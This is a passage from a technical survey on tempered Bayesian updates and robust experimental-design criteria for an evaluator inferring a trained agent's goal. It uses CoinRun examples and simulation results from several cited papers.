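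Suppose the evaluator stops as soon as M reaches 99. A quantity that never grows on average cannot gain from a stopping rule, so its expected value when the evaluator stops is still at most 1. If M reaches 99 with probability p, this expected value is at least 99 × p. Therefore

p ≤ 1/99.

This is a case of Ville's inequality. It covers the entire run of tests, so an evaluator may look at the posterior after every test and stop whenever it seems conclusive.

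When an agent presses half the time and the hypotheses are 0.42 and 0.6, an evaluator who keeps testing with η = 1 has a 57% to 60% chance of at some point holding odds of at least 99 to 1 for the worse hypothesis. With η = 0.1, the chance is about 0.6%, and the bound is 1%. But the evaluator again needs ten times as many tests to reach 99 to 1 for the better hypothesis, about 6,200 instead of 620 at the average rate of progress. When the hypotheses are 0.4 and 0.6, no η gives the bound. The log-odds then follow the random walk described earlier, and an evaluator who tests for long enough will be 99% sure of each hypothesis in turn.

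The guarantee depends on the prior. If the evaluator starts with odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the worse hypothesis, the bound rises from 1/99 to 10/99. With five equally likely hypotheses, the combined odds of the four worse ones start at 4 to 1, so the chance that they ever reach 99 to 1 is at most 4/99.

More importantly, the bound protects the best-fitting hypothesis, which may name the wrong goal. For example, the CoinRun evaluator puts accidental pick-ups at 5%, but the agent, which runs right, gets the coin in 59.13% of levels. "Seek the coin" is therefore the best-fitting hypothesis on the list. The central condition holds for η up to 0.125, and at those values it guarantees that the evaluator will probably never become 99% sure of the correct answer, "run right".

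### SafeBayes on a short list

In these small examples, SafeBayes does not reliably come close to the largest η at which the central condition holds, although Grünwald's theory suggests that it should. With the hypotheses 0.42 and 0.6, the posterior-averaged log-loss exceeds that of the better hypothesis by 0.0074 nats times the posterior probability of the worse one. Over an unlimited number of tests, this excess adds up to about 9 nats on average at η = 1 and 13 at η = 0.1. Of the rates up to 1, η = 1 has the lowest expected total, although it is about nine times the largest η that satisfies the central condition.

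SafeBayes selects η = 1 because it scores predictions, which false certainty hardly affects here. An evaluator who is sure of 0.6 instead of 0.42 loses only 0.0074 nats per test, while one who learns ten times more slowly has a similar loss for longer. When the two hypotheses are 0.4 and 0.6, they have the same expected log-loss, so every η has the same expected sum and SafeBayes picks one by chance. The mixability gap reveals the misspecification in this case, as Grünwald and van Ommen point out, but minimizing the sum does not make SafeBayes respond with a smaller η.

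Their regression problem differs in having a vast number of poor hypotheses, at least one of which is likely to fit the data by luck. The mixture of these can then include hypotheses much worse than the best one, so the posterior-averaged loss is large and a smaller η reduces it. In the abstract of the 2017 version, Grünwald and van Ommen report that SafeBayes tends to choose small rates as soon as hypercompression occurs. A list of five fixed goals leaves much less room for hypercompression. Grünwald and van Ommen also say in the supplementary material to that version that there are problems with wrong models that neither tempering nor SafeBayes can handle.

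### When the evaluator chooses the tests

Ville's bound requires only that the expected tempered odds not grow on the next test, given everything that has happened so far. The tests therefore need not be alike or chosen in advance. The evaluator may choose each one by expected information gain, or by any other rule based on past outcomes, as long as the central condition holds on every test the rule might select, with the same best-fitting hypothesis each time.

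Satisfying the central condition on average over the tests is not enough. In the earlier example, H1 fits better on test A and H2 fits better on test B. If the evaluator chooses between them at random with equal probability, H2 fits better overall, and the condition holds for η up to 0.147. But on test A alone, the odds of H1 over H2 grow on average at every positive η. A program that always runs A with η = 0.1 will be 99% sure of H1 after about 310 tests.

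This happens whenever a rival has a smaller expected log-loss on some test than the overall best hypothesis. Before relying on the bound, an evaluator would have to check that the same goal fits best on every test. This is hard to satisfy if no goal on the list is right, since a wrong goal that predicts well in one kind of situation may predict badly in another.

The limit on η can vary between tests even when the same goal is best on every test. If one test has a limit of 1 and another has a limit of 0.11, a single learning rate has to stay at or below 0.11 to be safe on both. The supermartingale argument also allows a separate rate for each test, so an evaluator who knew the limits could learn quickly from the first test and slowly from the second. If the agent remembers previous tests and changes its behavior, the condition has to hold for its behavior given that history.

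SafeBayes depends more heavily on how the tests were chosen. Grünwald proved that it finds the best hypothesis under three conditions. First, the observations must be independent draws from one fixed distribution. Second, no hypothesis can make any outcome more than a fixed number of times as probable as another hypothesis does. Third, the prior must give enough weight to hypotheses close to the best one. The proof applies to the average of all the posteriors computed along the way, not to the final posterior. A short list of goals meets the second condition if every goal gives every outcome a positive probability. Adaptive testing violates the first condition because each test depends on earlier outcomes.

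The scores are also hard to interpret. If an evaluator chose all the tests with the posterior for η = 1, SafeBayes can calculate how well the posterior for η = 0.1 would have predicted those outcomes, but an evaluator who had used η = 0.1 from the start might have run other tests. The score for η = 0.1 therefore describes a procedure that nobody would follow. The comparison may also be unfair to η = 1, because expected information gain favors tests on which the current posterior is divided between goals that predict different outcomes, and the posterior-averaged log-loss is high on such tests. To compare the rates fairly, the evaluator would have to run a separate series of tests for each rate, or score all the rates on randomly drawn tests.

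### Searching with the right answer on the list

A deliberately weakened update provably works with adaptive tests in one well-studied setting. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, considers a finite list of hypotheses, each of which answers yes or no to every possible question. One hypothesis is correct, but the searcher receives noisy answers, each wrong with probability at most α, which is less than one half.

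After each answer, the searcher multiplies the probability of every hypothesis that agrees with it by 1 − β and of every one that disagrees by β, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This is Bayes' rule when β equals the real error rate. Nowak instead requires β to be at least α, so that the update is "not overly aggressive". This resembles assuming a noisier agent. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.25, it has the same effect as tempering with η = 0.5, as in the earlier two-outcome example.

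Nowak tracks the combined odds of all the wrong hypotheses against the correct one. When a wrong hypothesis disagrees with the correct one on a question, its odds change on average by the factor

(1 − α) × β/(1 − β) + α × (1 − β)/β.

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.25, this factor is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. If the two hypotheses agree, their odds do not change. The combined odds are therefore a supermartingale for any sequence of questions, however the searcher chooses them. With β = α = 0.1, the factor is exactly 1. If the real error rate is 0.3 and the searcher still uses β = 0.25, the factor is 1.13 and the guarantee no longer holds.

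The weakened update also leads to a bound on the number of questions needed. The searcher asks the question that splits the current probability most evenly between yes and no, and randomizes somewhat when no question splits it well. Nowak proves that with N hypotheses and β above α, the probability of naming a wrong hypothesis after n questions is at most N × exp(−λn), where λ depends on α, β and the available questions. For example, with 1,000 linear boundaries as hypotheses, α = 0.1 and β = 0.25, λ is 0.1, so about 115 questions are enough to bring the error probability below 1%. The proof requires that the searcher can get from any question to any other through a series of available questions, with only one hypothesis's answer changing at each step. A handful of tests for an agent may not meet this requirement, but the supermartingale result does not depend on it.

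Other work on noisy search also uses cautious updates. Karp and Kleinberg studied a version in which the error rate varies between questions. According to *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023), they updated by a factor of about 1 ± 0.6ε instead of the true Bayesian factor of 1 ± 2ε. For small ε, this is the same as tempering with η = 0.3.

These results apply to an evaluator whose noise model is wrong but whose list contains the right goal. The correct hypothesis is then the best one on every question, as the adaptive version of the central condition requires. The error rate may differ between questions, and the searcher only needs an upper limit on it. But the correct answer must be more likely than the wrong one on every question, and repeating a question must give an independent answer. A deterministic agent that acts inconsistently with its goal on one test will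 do the same on every repetition, so the wrong answer has probability 1 on that test.

Nowak also addresses the case where the right answer may be missing, without relying on the weakened update. The searcher divides the available questions into three equal parts. One part is for the adaptive search. Another is for questions drawn at random from the situations of interest, and the searcher chooses the hypothesis that makes the fewest mistakes on them. If the two results differ, the searcher spends the last part on random questions about which the two hypotheses disagree, and keeps the one that makes fewer mistakes.

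The expected error rate of the final choice exceeds that of the better of the two procedures by at most √(3/n), where n is the total number of questions. This holds whatever the truth is, because random questions do not systematically miss the situations in which a hypothesis fails. But the evaluator must be able to draw questions from the situations that matter, and the guarantee is weak when n is small. With 300 questions, the margin is 10 percentage points, and reducing it to 1 point requires 30,000.

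## How down-weighting the likelihood changes which test is chosen

Tempering changes what the evaluator believes after a test, so it can also change which test they run next. Expected information gain is the average, over a test's possible outcomes, of how far the belief would move. The likelihood affects this average in three places. It shaped the current belief through earlier updates, it determines the imagined posterior (what the evaluator would believe if a given outcome occurred), and it sets the weight of each outcome in the average. Ordinary expected information gain uses the untempered likelihood in all three, but an evaluator can apply η in any of them, with different effects.

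### The belief carried into the next test

Suppose two goals start at even odds and the evidence so far puts one of them 6 nats behind. Under Bayes' rule, the trailing goal has a probability of 0.0025. A test with one outcome that is certain under this goal and impossible under the other has an expected gain of only 0.017 nats. If the evaluator has instead been updating with η = 0.3, the same evidence puts the goal 1.8 nats behind. Its probability is 0.14, and the test's expected gain is 0.41 nats, about 24 times as much.

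Down-weighting the likelihood can change which test the evaluator chooses. Suppose two goals are tied and a third is 6 nats behind both under Bayes' rule. One available test shows whether the third goal is the true one. The other gives some action a probability of 0.75 under the first goal, 0.25 under the second and 0.5 under the third. Under Bayes' rule, the expected information gain is 0.01 nats for the first test and 0.13 for the second, so the evaluator keeps trying to separate the two leading goals. With η = 0.3 in the earlier updates, the values are 0.27 and 0.12, and the evaluator checks the third goal first. If that goal fell behind because of a bad noise model, this test can correct the error.

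The drawback is that the evaluator also goes back to questions that the data have already answered. For example, if an evaluator starts at even odds and sees one fetched coin in the ledge test, repeating the test is worth 0.12 nats under Bayes' rule and 0.42 nats with η = 0.3. Barlas and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulated search for two signal sources with a correct model. When they combined ordinary expected information gain with a more cautious update, the estimate of how much was left to learn was higher than with Bayes' rule.

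An evaluator who trusts the likelihood but doubts the current belief can choose a test that stays informative if that belief is slightly wrong. Go and Isaac (2022), in *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets*, rank tests by roughly the smallest expected information gain under any belief close to the current one. In their example, a doctor has two blood tests for a condition. The first almost never misses the condition but wrongly flags half of healthy patients, while the second is wrong 18.4% of the time whether or not the patient has it. If the patient has the condition with probability 0.5, both tests have an expected gain of 0.22 nats. If that probability could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the first test's expected gain could be as low as 0.195 nats, while the second's would be at least 0.208, so a cautious doctor picks the second.

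### Letting the loss weight the outcomes

The Gibbs expected information gain, which Barlas and colleagues introduced, puts η into the imagined update and the outcome weights. For a short list of goals, the calculation goes like this:

1. For every goal and outcome, compute exp(−η × loss). With the log-loss this is the likelihood raised to the power η.
2. For every outcome, average these numbers over the goals, using the current probabilities.
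3. Divide the averages by their sum, so that they add up to 1. These are the outcome weights.
4. For every outcome, compute the Gibbs posterior and its divergence from the current belief.
5. Multiply each divergence by its weight and add up the results.

At η = 1 with the log-loss, this is ordinary expected information gain.

Suppose an evaluator gives even odds to "seek the coin" and "run right", and can choose between two new CoinRun tests, for which the numbers here are invented. In test A the coin lies almost in the agent's path, so a coin-seeker picks it up 99% of the time and an agent running right picks it up 75% of the time. In test B the coin is harder to reach, and the rates fall to 75% for the coin-seeker and 25% for the agent running right. The ordinary expected information gain is 0.077 nats for A and 0.131 nats for B.

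At η = 0.5, the tempered likelihoods of a pick-up in test A are √0.99 = 0.995 and √0.75 = 0.866, which average 0.931. For a miss they are 0.1 and 0.5, which average 0.3. Dividing each average by their sum gives weights of 0.76 for a pick-up and 0.24 for a miss. A pick-up would move the belief by 0.002 nats and a miss by 0.243, so the weighted average for test A is 0.061 nats. For test B it is 0.036, so the Gibbs criterion selects A.

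Tempering the weights accounts for most of the shift from test B to test A. If the evaluator tempers only the imagined update and keeps the ordinary weights, B stays ahead until η falls to about 0.4. If the evaluator also tempers the weights, A overtakes B at about 0.74. A miss in test A has an ordinary weight of 0.13. Raising the probabilities to a power below 1 flattens them, which almost doubles that weight at η = 0.5.

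Barlas and colleagues want the weights to express how much the evaluator trusts an outcome, and say they need not match how likely the evaluator thinks the outcome is. An outcome that looks contaminated should have little influence on the choice of test, just as it has little influence on the posterior. This reasoning suits losses that discount outliers, but the log-loss does not discount them, and tempering it gives the rare outcome more influence on the choice than it had before.

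The division in step 3 can also change the ranking of tests, as Barlas and colleagues acknowledge. At η = 0.72, A ranks higher with the division (0.076 nats to 0.072), but B ranks higher without it (0.086 to 0.084). The 2025 version of the paper left the division out, and an October 2026 revision includes it.

Even with the division, the result reflects more than what the outcome reveals. The tempered outcome probabilities under each goal no longer add up to 1, and their total is larger for goals that make less certain predictions. In test A at η = 0.5, the totals are 1.09 for "seek the coin" and 1.37 for "run right". The weighting therefore acts as if "run right" had a probability of 0.555 before the test, though the evaluator gave it 0.5. Barlas and colleagues prove that their criterion equals a mutual information, the usual measure of how much an outcome reveals about the goal, plus the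 divergence caused by this shift. The shift contributes 0.006 of the 0.061 nats in test A and nothing in test B, where the two totals are equal.

### What the Gibbs criterion prefers when η is small

When η is close to zero, the Gibbs criterion with the log-loss has a simple form. A likelihood raised to a small power is roughly 1 + η × log-likelihood, so an outcome multiplies the probability of each goal by about

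1 + η × (its log-likelihood − the average log-likelihood over the goals).

The divergence produced by such a small change is half the average of its square, which is η²/2 times the variance of the log-likelihood over the goals. Meanwhile, all the tempered likelihoods approach 1, so the outcome weights become equal. Therefore

Gibbs expected information gain ≈ (η²/2) × average over outcomes of the variance of the log-likelihood,

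where the current belief supplies the probabilities for the variance and every outcome counts equally in the average. As Barlas and colleagues prove, the gain goes to zero as η does, but the ranking of the tests remains. In test B the variance is 0.30 for both outcomes. In test A it is 0.02 for a pick-up and 2.59 for a miss, with an average of 1.30. A is therefore worth about four times as much as B when η is very small.

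This ranking depends heavily on the smallest probabilities on the list. Suppose the evaluator says that a coin-seeker misses the coin in test A only once in a million levels. The ordinary gain rises from 0.077 to 0.096 nats, which is still below that of test B. But in the limit of small η, the Gibbs criterion is now about 64 times as high for A as for B. Evaluators usually lower η because they distrust the likelihood, and the chance that a reliable agent fails is one of the hardest parts of the likelihood to estimate. If a coin-seeker actually misses 5% of such coins, the ordinary gain from test A is only 0.042 nats.

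A bounded loss, such as the Brier score, avoids this. Under the Brier score, the two goals' losses differ by 0.12 for a pick-up and 0.84 for a miss in test A, and by 1 for either outcome in test B. The average variance is then 0.09 for A and 0.25 for B, so B ranks first. B also ranks first at η = 1, with 0.11 nats to A's 0.02.

Barlas and colleagues plot how the best tests change in two problems with continuous outcomes. When they fit a straight line, the best measurement points under the ordinary criterion are at the very ends of the range. With the log-loss and η = 0.1, they are slightly further in. When they choose times at which to measure a drug, on a scale that ends at 24, the best times under the log-loss are between 15 and 20 at both η = 1 and η = 0.4. Score matching moves the best times to between 13 and 17, and its weighted version moves them to between 22 and 24. In the drug problem,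 changing the loss moves the chosen times more than changing η does.

### Imagining outcomes with another model

The outcome weights can come from a model separate from the goal hypotheses. *Gibbs optimal design of experiments* (Overstall, Holloway-Brown and McGree, 2025) keeps the Gibbs posterior for inference but weights possible outcomes with such a model, called the designer distribution. This model should be as close as possible to the real process. Nobody will fit it to the data afterward, so it does not have to be useful for answering the experiment's question.

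Their example is an experimenter who wants to fit a polynomial. The designer distribution can give every setting its own average result, unrelated to the others. The experimenter could not learn the curve's shape from such a model, but it is flexible enough to cover curves that the polynomial cannot match. An evaluator of trained agents could similarly use the pick-up rates of earlier agents to predict what the next one will do, without linking those rates to any goal.

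If the list may be wrong, the criterion also has to define what counts as the right answer. For each imagined process, Overstall and colleagues take the hypothesis with the smallest expected loss under that process as the target. One can then score an outcome by the logarithm of the target's posterior probability. Subtracting the logarithm of the target's current probability makes this score comparable with the other criteria.

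Suppose the evaluator uses the goal hypotheses themselves as the designer distribution and sets η = 0.5. Test A then has a value of 0.065 nats and test B has a value of 0.100, so B is better. If the designer distribution instead treats every pick-up rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, test B stays at 0.100 but test A rises to 0.225, so A is better. Test A's value rises because a miss is the outcome that separates the goals in that test, and misses are now as common as pick-ups.

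Test A also wins under the flat distribution at η = 1, so η does not cause the reversal. The reversal also shows a risk in the method, because the evaluator is no longer asking the same question in both tests. In test A, "run right" fits better than "seek the coin" at any pick-up rate below 92%, so a flat distribution makes "run right" the target 92% of the time. In test B, the two goals are equally likely to be the target. Part of A's advantage comes from an implausible assumption about how often agents miss an easy coin. Real records of similar agents would make the designer distribution much less arbitrary.

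### A game against nature

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) derives a criterion from a worst-case game. The evaluator chooses tests, and an opponent called nature chooses how goals and outcomes are really related, so as to leave the evaluator with as little information as possible.

Let p(h, x) be the probability that the evaluator's model gives to goal h together with outcome x, and let q(h, x) be the opponent's choice. After seeing x, the evaluator reports a probability for every goal. The payoff is the logarithm of the probability reported for the actual goal minus the logarithm of its current probability. The best report is the posterior computed from q, which makes the average payoff

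U = divergence of q(h, x) from belief(h) × q(x).

An unrestricted opponent would make the outcome independent of the goal, and the evaluator would learn nothing. Abdulsamad and colleagues therefore limit how far q may diverge from p. The limit applies to the average over the tests that the evaluator might run, so the opponent can concentrate the distortion on the most informative ones. Mathematically, this amounts to charging the opponent a price β for every nat of divergence, the same for all tests. The opponent then minimizes

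U + β × (divergence of q from p).

To solve this, first replace q(x) in U by some fixed distribution ν(x). The minimum is then a weighted geometric average of two distributions:

q(h, x) ∝ [belief(h) × ν(x)]^(1−η) × [belief(h) × P(x | h)]^η, where η = β/(1 + β).

Once the outcome is known, ν(x) is the same for every goal and cancels. The two powers of belief(h) combine into one, which leaves

q(h | x) ∝ belief(h) × P(x | h)^η.

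This is the power posterior. An evaluator who prepares for this opponent should therefore temper the likelihood, with a learning rate η set by the penalty on distortion. A penalty of 1 gives η = 0.5, and a very large penalty gives η close to 1, which is nearly ordinary Bayes.

It remains to choose ν. The best choice for the opponent is proportional to [average of P(x | h)^η]^(1/η), with the average taken over the goals under the current belief. Putting this back into the formula gives the robust expected information gain:

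(η/(η − 1)) × log( sum over outcomes of [average of P(x | h)^η]^(1/η) ).

For test B at η = 0.5, the average is (√0.75 + √0.25)/2 = 0.683 for each outcome. Its square is 0.467, the sum over both outcomes is 0.933, and the robust gain is −log 0.933 = 0.069 nats. Only 0.036 nats of this is the evaluator's gain in the opponent's version of the test, and the other 0.033 is the opponent's penalty for the distortion.

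Information theorists call this formula Sibson's mutual information of order η. *Sibson α-Mutual Information and its Variational Representations* (Esposito, Gastpar and Issa, 2024) says that mutual information has several competing generalizations, with no agreement on the correct one. It argues for making Sibson's the standard and proves that Sibson's version equals the same minimum that appears in the game. Sibson's mutual information never increases when η falls, and it is zero only if the outcome is independent of the goal.

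Esposito and colleagues also prove an upper limit that depends on the evaluator's current uncertainty and falls as η falls, unless the goals are equally likely. This decrease partly offsets the effect of tempering the current belief. In the first example, a test that isolates the trailing goal was worth 0.017 nats under Bayes' rule and 0.41 nats after tempering with η = 0.3. If the evaluator also chooses tests by the robust criterion at η = 0.3, the test is worth 0.22 nats, still far more than under Bayes' rule.

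### Rare decisive outcomes and steady gains

The table compares tests A and B at even odds, so that only the imagined update and the outcome weights vary. All values are in nats.

| η | Tempered update, ordinary weights: A / B | Gibbs criterion: A / B | Robust criterion: A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.077 / 0.131 | 0.077 / 0.131 | 0.077 / 0.131 |
| 0.8 | 0.062 / 0.088 | 0.078 / 0.088 | 0.066 / 0.107 |
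| 0.7 | 0.053 / 0.069 | 0.075 / 0.069 | 0.060 / 0.095 |
| 0.5 | 0.034 / 0.036 | 0.061 / 0.036 | 0.045 / 0.069 |
| 0.2 | 0.007 / 0.006 | 0.019 / 0.006 | 0.019 / 0.028 |

The Gibbs criterion switches from test B to test A between η = 0.8 and 0.7, while the robust criterion stays with B even as η approaches 0. Both give the same power posterior after a given outcome, so they disagree because they assign the outcomes different probabilities before the test. In test A, the evaluator learns much only from a miss, which its model gives a probability of 0.13. At η = 0.5, the Gibbs criterion raises this probability to 0.24. The opponent in the robust criterion's game lowers it to 0.09, because making the informative outcome rarer is an easy way to limit what the evaluator learns. The opponent can't do this in test B, where both outcomes are equally informative.

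Abdulsamad and colleagues give a second formula for the robust gain, which shows the same effect. It computes a gain for each outcome from the Rényi divergence, a relative of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and then averages these gains with a penalty for variation. At η = 0.5, the gain in test B is 0.069 nats for every outcome, while in test A it is 0.005 nats for a pick-up and 0.368 for a miss. The plain average for test A is 0.052 nats, and the penalty reduces it to 0.045.

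Close to η = 1, the robust criterion is approximately

ordinary expected information gain − ((1 − η)/2) × variance of log(posterior/prior),

where the posterior and prior are those of the goal the agent actually has, and the variance is over goals and outcomes together. One might expect test A to have the larger variance, but it is 0.097 for A and 0.226 for B. In test B, a quarter of the outcomes point to the wrong goal and cut the probability of the right one from 0.5 to 0.25. Misleading outcomes in test A are usually mild. At η = 0.8 the penalty is thus about 0.01 nats for A and 0.02 for B. B stays ahead because its lead was larger than the difference. So the robust criterion has two dislikes, gains that depend on a rare outcome and evidence that often misleads, and they can pull in opposite directions.

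The blood tests illustrate the second. At even odds and η = 0.5, the robust gain is 0.158 nats for the test that almost never misses the condition and 0.119 for the one that is wrong 18.4% of the time. Go and Isaac's cautious doctor, who doubted only the prior, chose the second test. The first test is the better choice if an opponent can also distort the likelihood. But the opponent cannot produce an outcome that the model rules out, because the divergence would be infinite. The first test looks robust only because the doctor is certain that a sick patient will not test negative.

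The robust criterion can also lead to peculiar tests. Abdulsamad and colleagues consider an experiment that compares the success rates of two variants, with 100 participants to divide between them. At η = 1 the criterion assigns 41 participants to the first variant. This falls to 33 at η = 0.53 and 18 at η = 0.28. At 0.15 or below, all 100 go to the second variant, so the experiment provides no data on the first. The version of the Gibbs criterion without the division never assigns fewer than 30 to the first variant over the same range. Abdulsamad and colleagues mention overly conservative designs as a possible drawback of planning for the worst case.

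Abdulsamad and colleagues show that the robust criterion and the revised Gibbs criterion are identical in linear regression with normal errors of known size, where tempering amounts to assuming larger errors. The two criteria usually differ for an agent that picks among a few actions, because the sum of its tempered probabilities varies with the goal and the test.

### One model for design and inference, or two

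These proposals differ on whether an evaluator who no longer trusts the likelihood for inference should use the same weakened likelihood to choose tests.

Barlas and colleagues want the loss to replace the likelihood in both inference and the choice of tests, and they describe methods that use different assumptions for the two tasks as incoherent. However, the parallel with ordinary Bayes is weaker than it looks, because in ordinary Bayes the outcome weights are what the evaluator expects to happen. Barlas and colleagues concede that their weights have no such immediate interpretation. The evaluator in test A gives a miss a weight of 0.24 without believing that it will happen 24% of the time, and it is hard to see why an evaluator should use that weight to choose tests.

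Overstall and colleagues take the opposite view. They argue that choosing tests with the model used for inference assumes that the model is true, an assumption Gibbs posteriors were meant to avoid. They cite Etzioni and Kadane, who in 1993 studied experiments whose designer and analyst have different priors. They also cite Overstall and McGree, who later kept Bayesian inference but predicted the outcomes with an alternative, more complex model. Using different priors or models in this way is not irrational, because predicting behavior and explaining it are different tasks.

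Barlas and colleagues object that experimenters often have no distribution they know is close to the truth. This is a serious problem for an evaluator testing the first agent of its kind, and the flat distribution in the coin example shows the harm a poor substitute can do. The problem is less serious if the evaluator has records of similar agents in similar tests. Those records may predict the next agent's behavior much better than a list of goals combined with a guessed noise model.

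Abdulsamad and colleagues think the choice of tests and the update should both follow from one stated problem. They call the other two approaches "ad hoc" because each adds a Gibbs posterior to the design criterion without deriving it from an account of how the model might be wrong. Their own derivation explains why the same η belongs in both places, but it depends on the game, and an agent whose goal is missing from the list has no particular tendency to behave in the least informative way. The game also covers only one test at a time and takes η as given. Abdulsamad and colleagues treat η as a subjective choice, like the prior, and leave open how to adjust it as data come in. Barlas and colleagues add that the method cannot use other losses, so an evaluator who wants to limit the effect of a single surprising action needs a different method.

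An evaluator can also change only how it chooses tests. Tang and colleagues keep ordinary Bayesian inference and favor tests that resemble the situations of interest. Their results depend on how strongly they favor such tests. In a regression problem with a badly wrong model, both of their rules did worse than random choice when they gave informativeness much more weight than representativeness. If the update remains ordinary Bayes, the evaluator still becomes overconfident at the usual speed.

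For a short list of goals, an evaluator can quickly compute all of these criteria. If they pick the same test, the choice among them makes no practical difference. If only the Gibbs criterion prefers a test, the evaluator should check whether the test's value under that criterion comes from one very small probability, and whether any evidence supports that probability. The case for the robust criterion is stronger when the evaluator can predict outcomes only from the goal hypotheses themselves. Good records of similar agents are a reason to use a designer distribution instead.

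Like ordinary expected information gain, all of these criteria assign zero value to a test on which the listed goals make the same prediction, even if that test would reveal that the right goal is missing from the list. The evaluator has to set aside some tests to check for a missing goal and choose them in another way, for example at random.

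## Simulation studies of tempered test selection

In a simulation, researchers set the truth themselves, so they can check whether a way of choosing tests leads to better answers. Barlas et al. and Abdulsamad et al. each ran simulations to check their own criteria for choosing tests. Their results support a more cautious update in several settings, but the evidence for choosing tests differently is weaker.

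### Four problems with faulty data or noise

Barlas and colleagues simulated four problems, in which a learner fits a straight line to 10 measurements, estimates how the body handles a drug from 5 blood samples, infers a consumer's preferences from 10 answers, or locates two signal sources from 30 readings.

Each problem has three versions. In the first, the learner's model is correct. In the second, each observation has a 30% to 50% chance of being an outlier, meaning a random amount is subtracted from it. In the third, the noise differs in size or shape from what the model assumes.

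After the last test, the researchers compared the learner's predictions with the true process without outliers over the whole range of possible tests. They mostly used the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. They could not compute it for the consumer problem, so they used the root-mean-square error there.

In each cell below, the first number is for Bayes' rule with ordinary expected information gain, and the second is for a power posterior with the Gibbs criterion. Lower numbers are better, and only those in the same cell are comparable.

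| Problem | Tests | η | Correct model | Outliers | Wrong noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 10 | 0.8 | 0.134 / 0.189 | 0.548 / 0.571 | 0.162 / 0.177 |
| Drug | 5 | 0.2 | 0.111 / 0.264 | 0.516 / 0.499 | 0.237 / 0.245 |
| Consumer choice | 10 | 0.6 | 0.144 / 0.139 | 0.205 / 0.150 | 0.346 / 0.322 |
| Location | 30 | 0.4 | 0.0001 / 0.003 | 0.124 / 0.087 | 0.046 / 0.050 |

(The main regression results use η = 1 with a different loss. A power posterior with η = 1 is just Bayes' rule, so the table shows 0.8.)

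Tempering reduced the error by more than a quarter in two cases, consumer choice and location finding with outliers. The location result comes from only 20 simulated runs, and the reduction is about one and a half times its standard error. When the model was correct, tempering made the predictions worse in every problem except consumer choice, and in the drug problem it more than doubled the error.

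Changing the loss helped more against outliers than lowering η did. In the drug problem, where half the samples were outliers, the power posterior's error was 0.499 at η = 0.2, 0.500 at 0.6 and 0.511 at 0.8, against 0.516 for Bayes' rule. Weighted score matching, which discounts outlying observations, had an error of 0.367 at η = 0.2. It also had the lowest errors with outliers in regression (0.480) and location finding (0.034 or 0.039, depending on the discount used). But an evaluator cannot use weighted score matching when an agent picks one of a few actions.

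### Learning preferences from choices

The consumer problem is the closest of the four to goal testing, because the learner infers what an agent wants from its choices. Each question offers two baskets, with up to 100 units of each of three goods. The simulated consumer answers on a sliding scale from 0 to 1. The assumed value of a basket is

(sum of weight × quantity^ρ over the three goods)^(1/ρ).

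The learner estimates the weights, ρ (which determines how easily one good can replace another) and a parameter that controls how strongly a difference in value affects the answer. The true preferences are drawn from the learner's own prior. In the version with outliers, 40% of the answers shift toward the second basket by at least half the length of the answer scale, or to its end if that is closer. In the version with the wrong noise level, the consumer's answers are 4 or 10 times as noisy as the model assumes.

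Barlas and colleagues combined the power posterior with three ways of choosing questions. These are the errors with outliers:

| η in the update | Gibbs criterion | Ordinary information gain | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.152 | 0.154 | 0.150 |
| 0.6 | 0.150 | 0.189 | 0.155 |
| 0.8 | 0.168 | 0.187 | 0.146 |

Bayes' rule with ordinary information gain had an error of 0.205. The standard errors are between 0.012 and 0.019, so the table gives no reason to prefer the Gibbs criterion to random questions. Random questions also did well when the model was correct, with an error of 0.131 at η = 0.6.

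The published tables do not include random questions with Bayes' rule, so some of the improvement in the last column may come from dropping adaptive selection rather than from tempering. The middle column is better evidence for tempering because it differs from the ordinary method only in the update. The improvement there is clear at η = 0.2, from 0.205 to 0.154, but smaller than its standard error at 0.6 and 0.8.

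### Separating the update from the choice of tests

For the other three problems, Barlas and colleagues ran the same comparison with weighted score matching. With outliers, the errors were:

| Problem | Bayes' rule, ordinary gain | Robust update, ordinary gain | Robust update, Gibbs criterion | Robust update, random tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.548 | 0.499 | 0.480 | 0.573 |
| Drug | 0.516 | 0.399 | 0.367 | 0.424 |
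| Location | 0.124 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 0.065 |

Changing only the update accounts for 72% of the total improvement in regression, 79% in the drug problem and 86% in location finding. The Gibbs criterion accounts for the rest, but its contribution is much larger than the standard error only in the drug problem. Sloman and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave a learner a noisier model.

Even in the drug problem, the advantage of the Gibbs criterion depends on η. At η = 0.6, its error with outliers was 0.79, compared with 0.64 for ordinary information gain and 0.59 for random tests, all with the same robust update. Bayes' rule did better than all three.

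Barlas and colleagues also tried the Gibbs update with ordinary outcome weights, which they treat as the method of Overstall and colleagues. In regression with outliers, the error rose only from 0.480 to 0.489, with standard errors of about 0.03. The simulation used the faulty model in place of a separate designer distribution, so it is not a fair test of that method.

Barlas and colleagues also tested R-IDeA, Tang and colleagues' rule with factors for both representativeness and de-amplification. With outliers, its error was higher than that of ordinary adaptive testing in regression (0.721 against 0.548) and the drug problem (1.35 against 0.516), but lower in location finding (0.101 against 0.124). Its error was also slightly lower in regression with the wrong noise (0.137 against 0.162). Barlas and colleagues suggest that R-IDeA has trouble with outliers because it chooses tests using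 a separate set of real data and may not discard the bad observations.

These four problems do not suit R-IDeA. Tang and colleagues tested it on errors such as fitting a line to a curve, and none of the four has an error of that kind. R-IDeA's published root-mean-square error in the drug problem with a correct model is 0.24, but the measurement noise alone has a standard deviation of at least 0.32. No prediction could have an error that low under the stated formula, so the figure may have been calculated differently.

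### Where caution backfired

In both faulty versions of the drug problem, the power posterior's predictions got worse as the learner collected more data. With η = 0.2, five samples count as one. Barlas and colleagues think this rate was too low for the log-loss, and a higher rate did help when the noise was misspecified (0.218 at η = 0.6). With outliers, the higher rate made almost no difference to the final error. Tempering reduces the influence of a bad observation but doesn't change its direction, so further bad data can still make the predictions worse.

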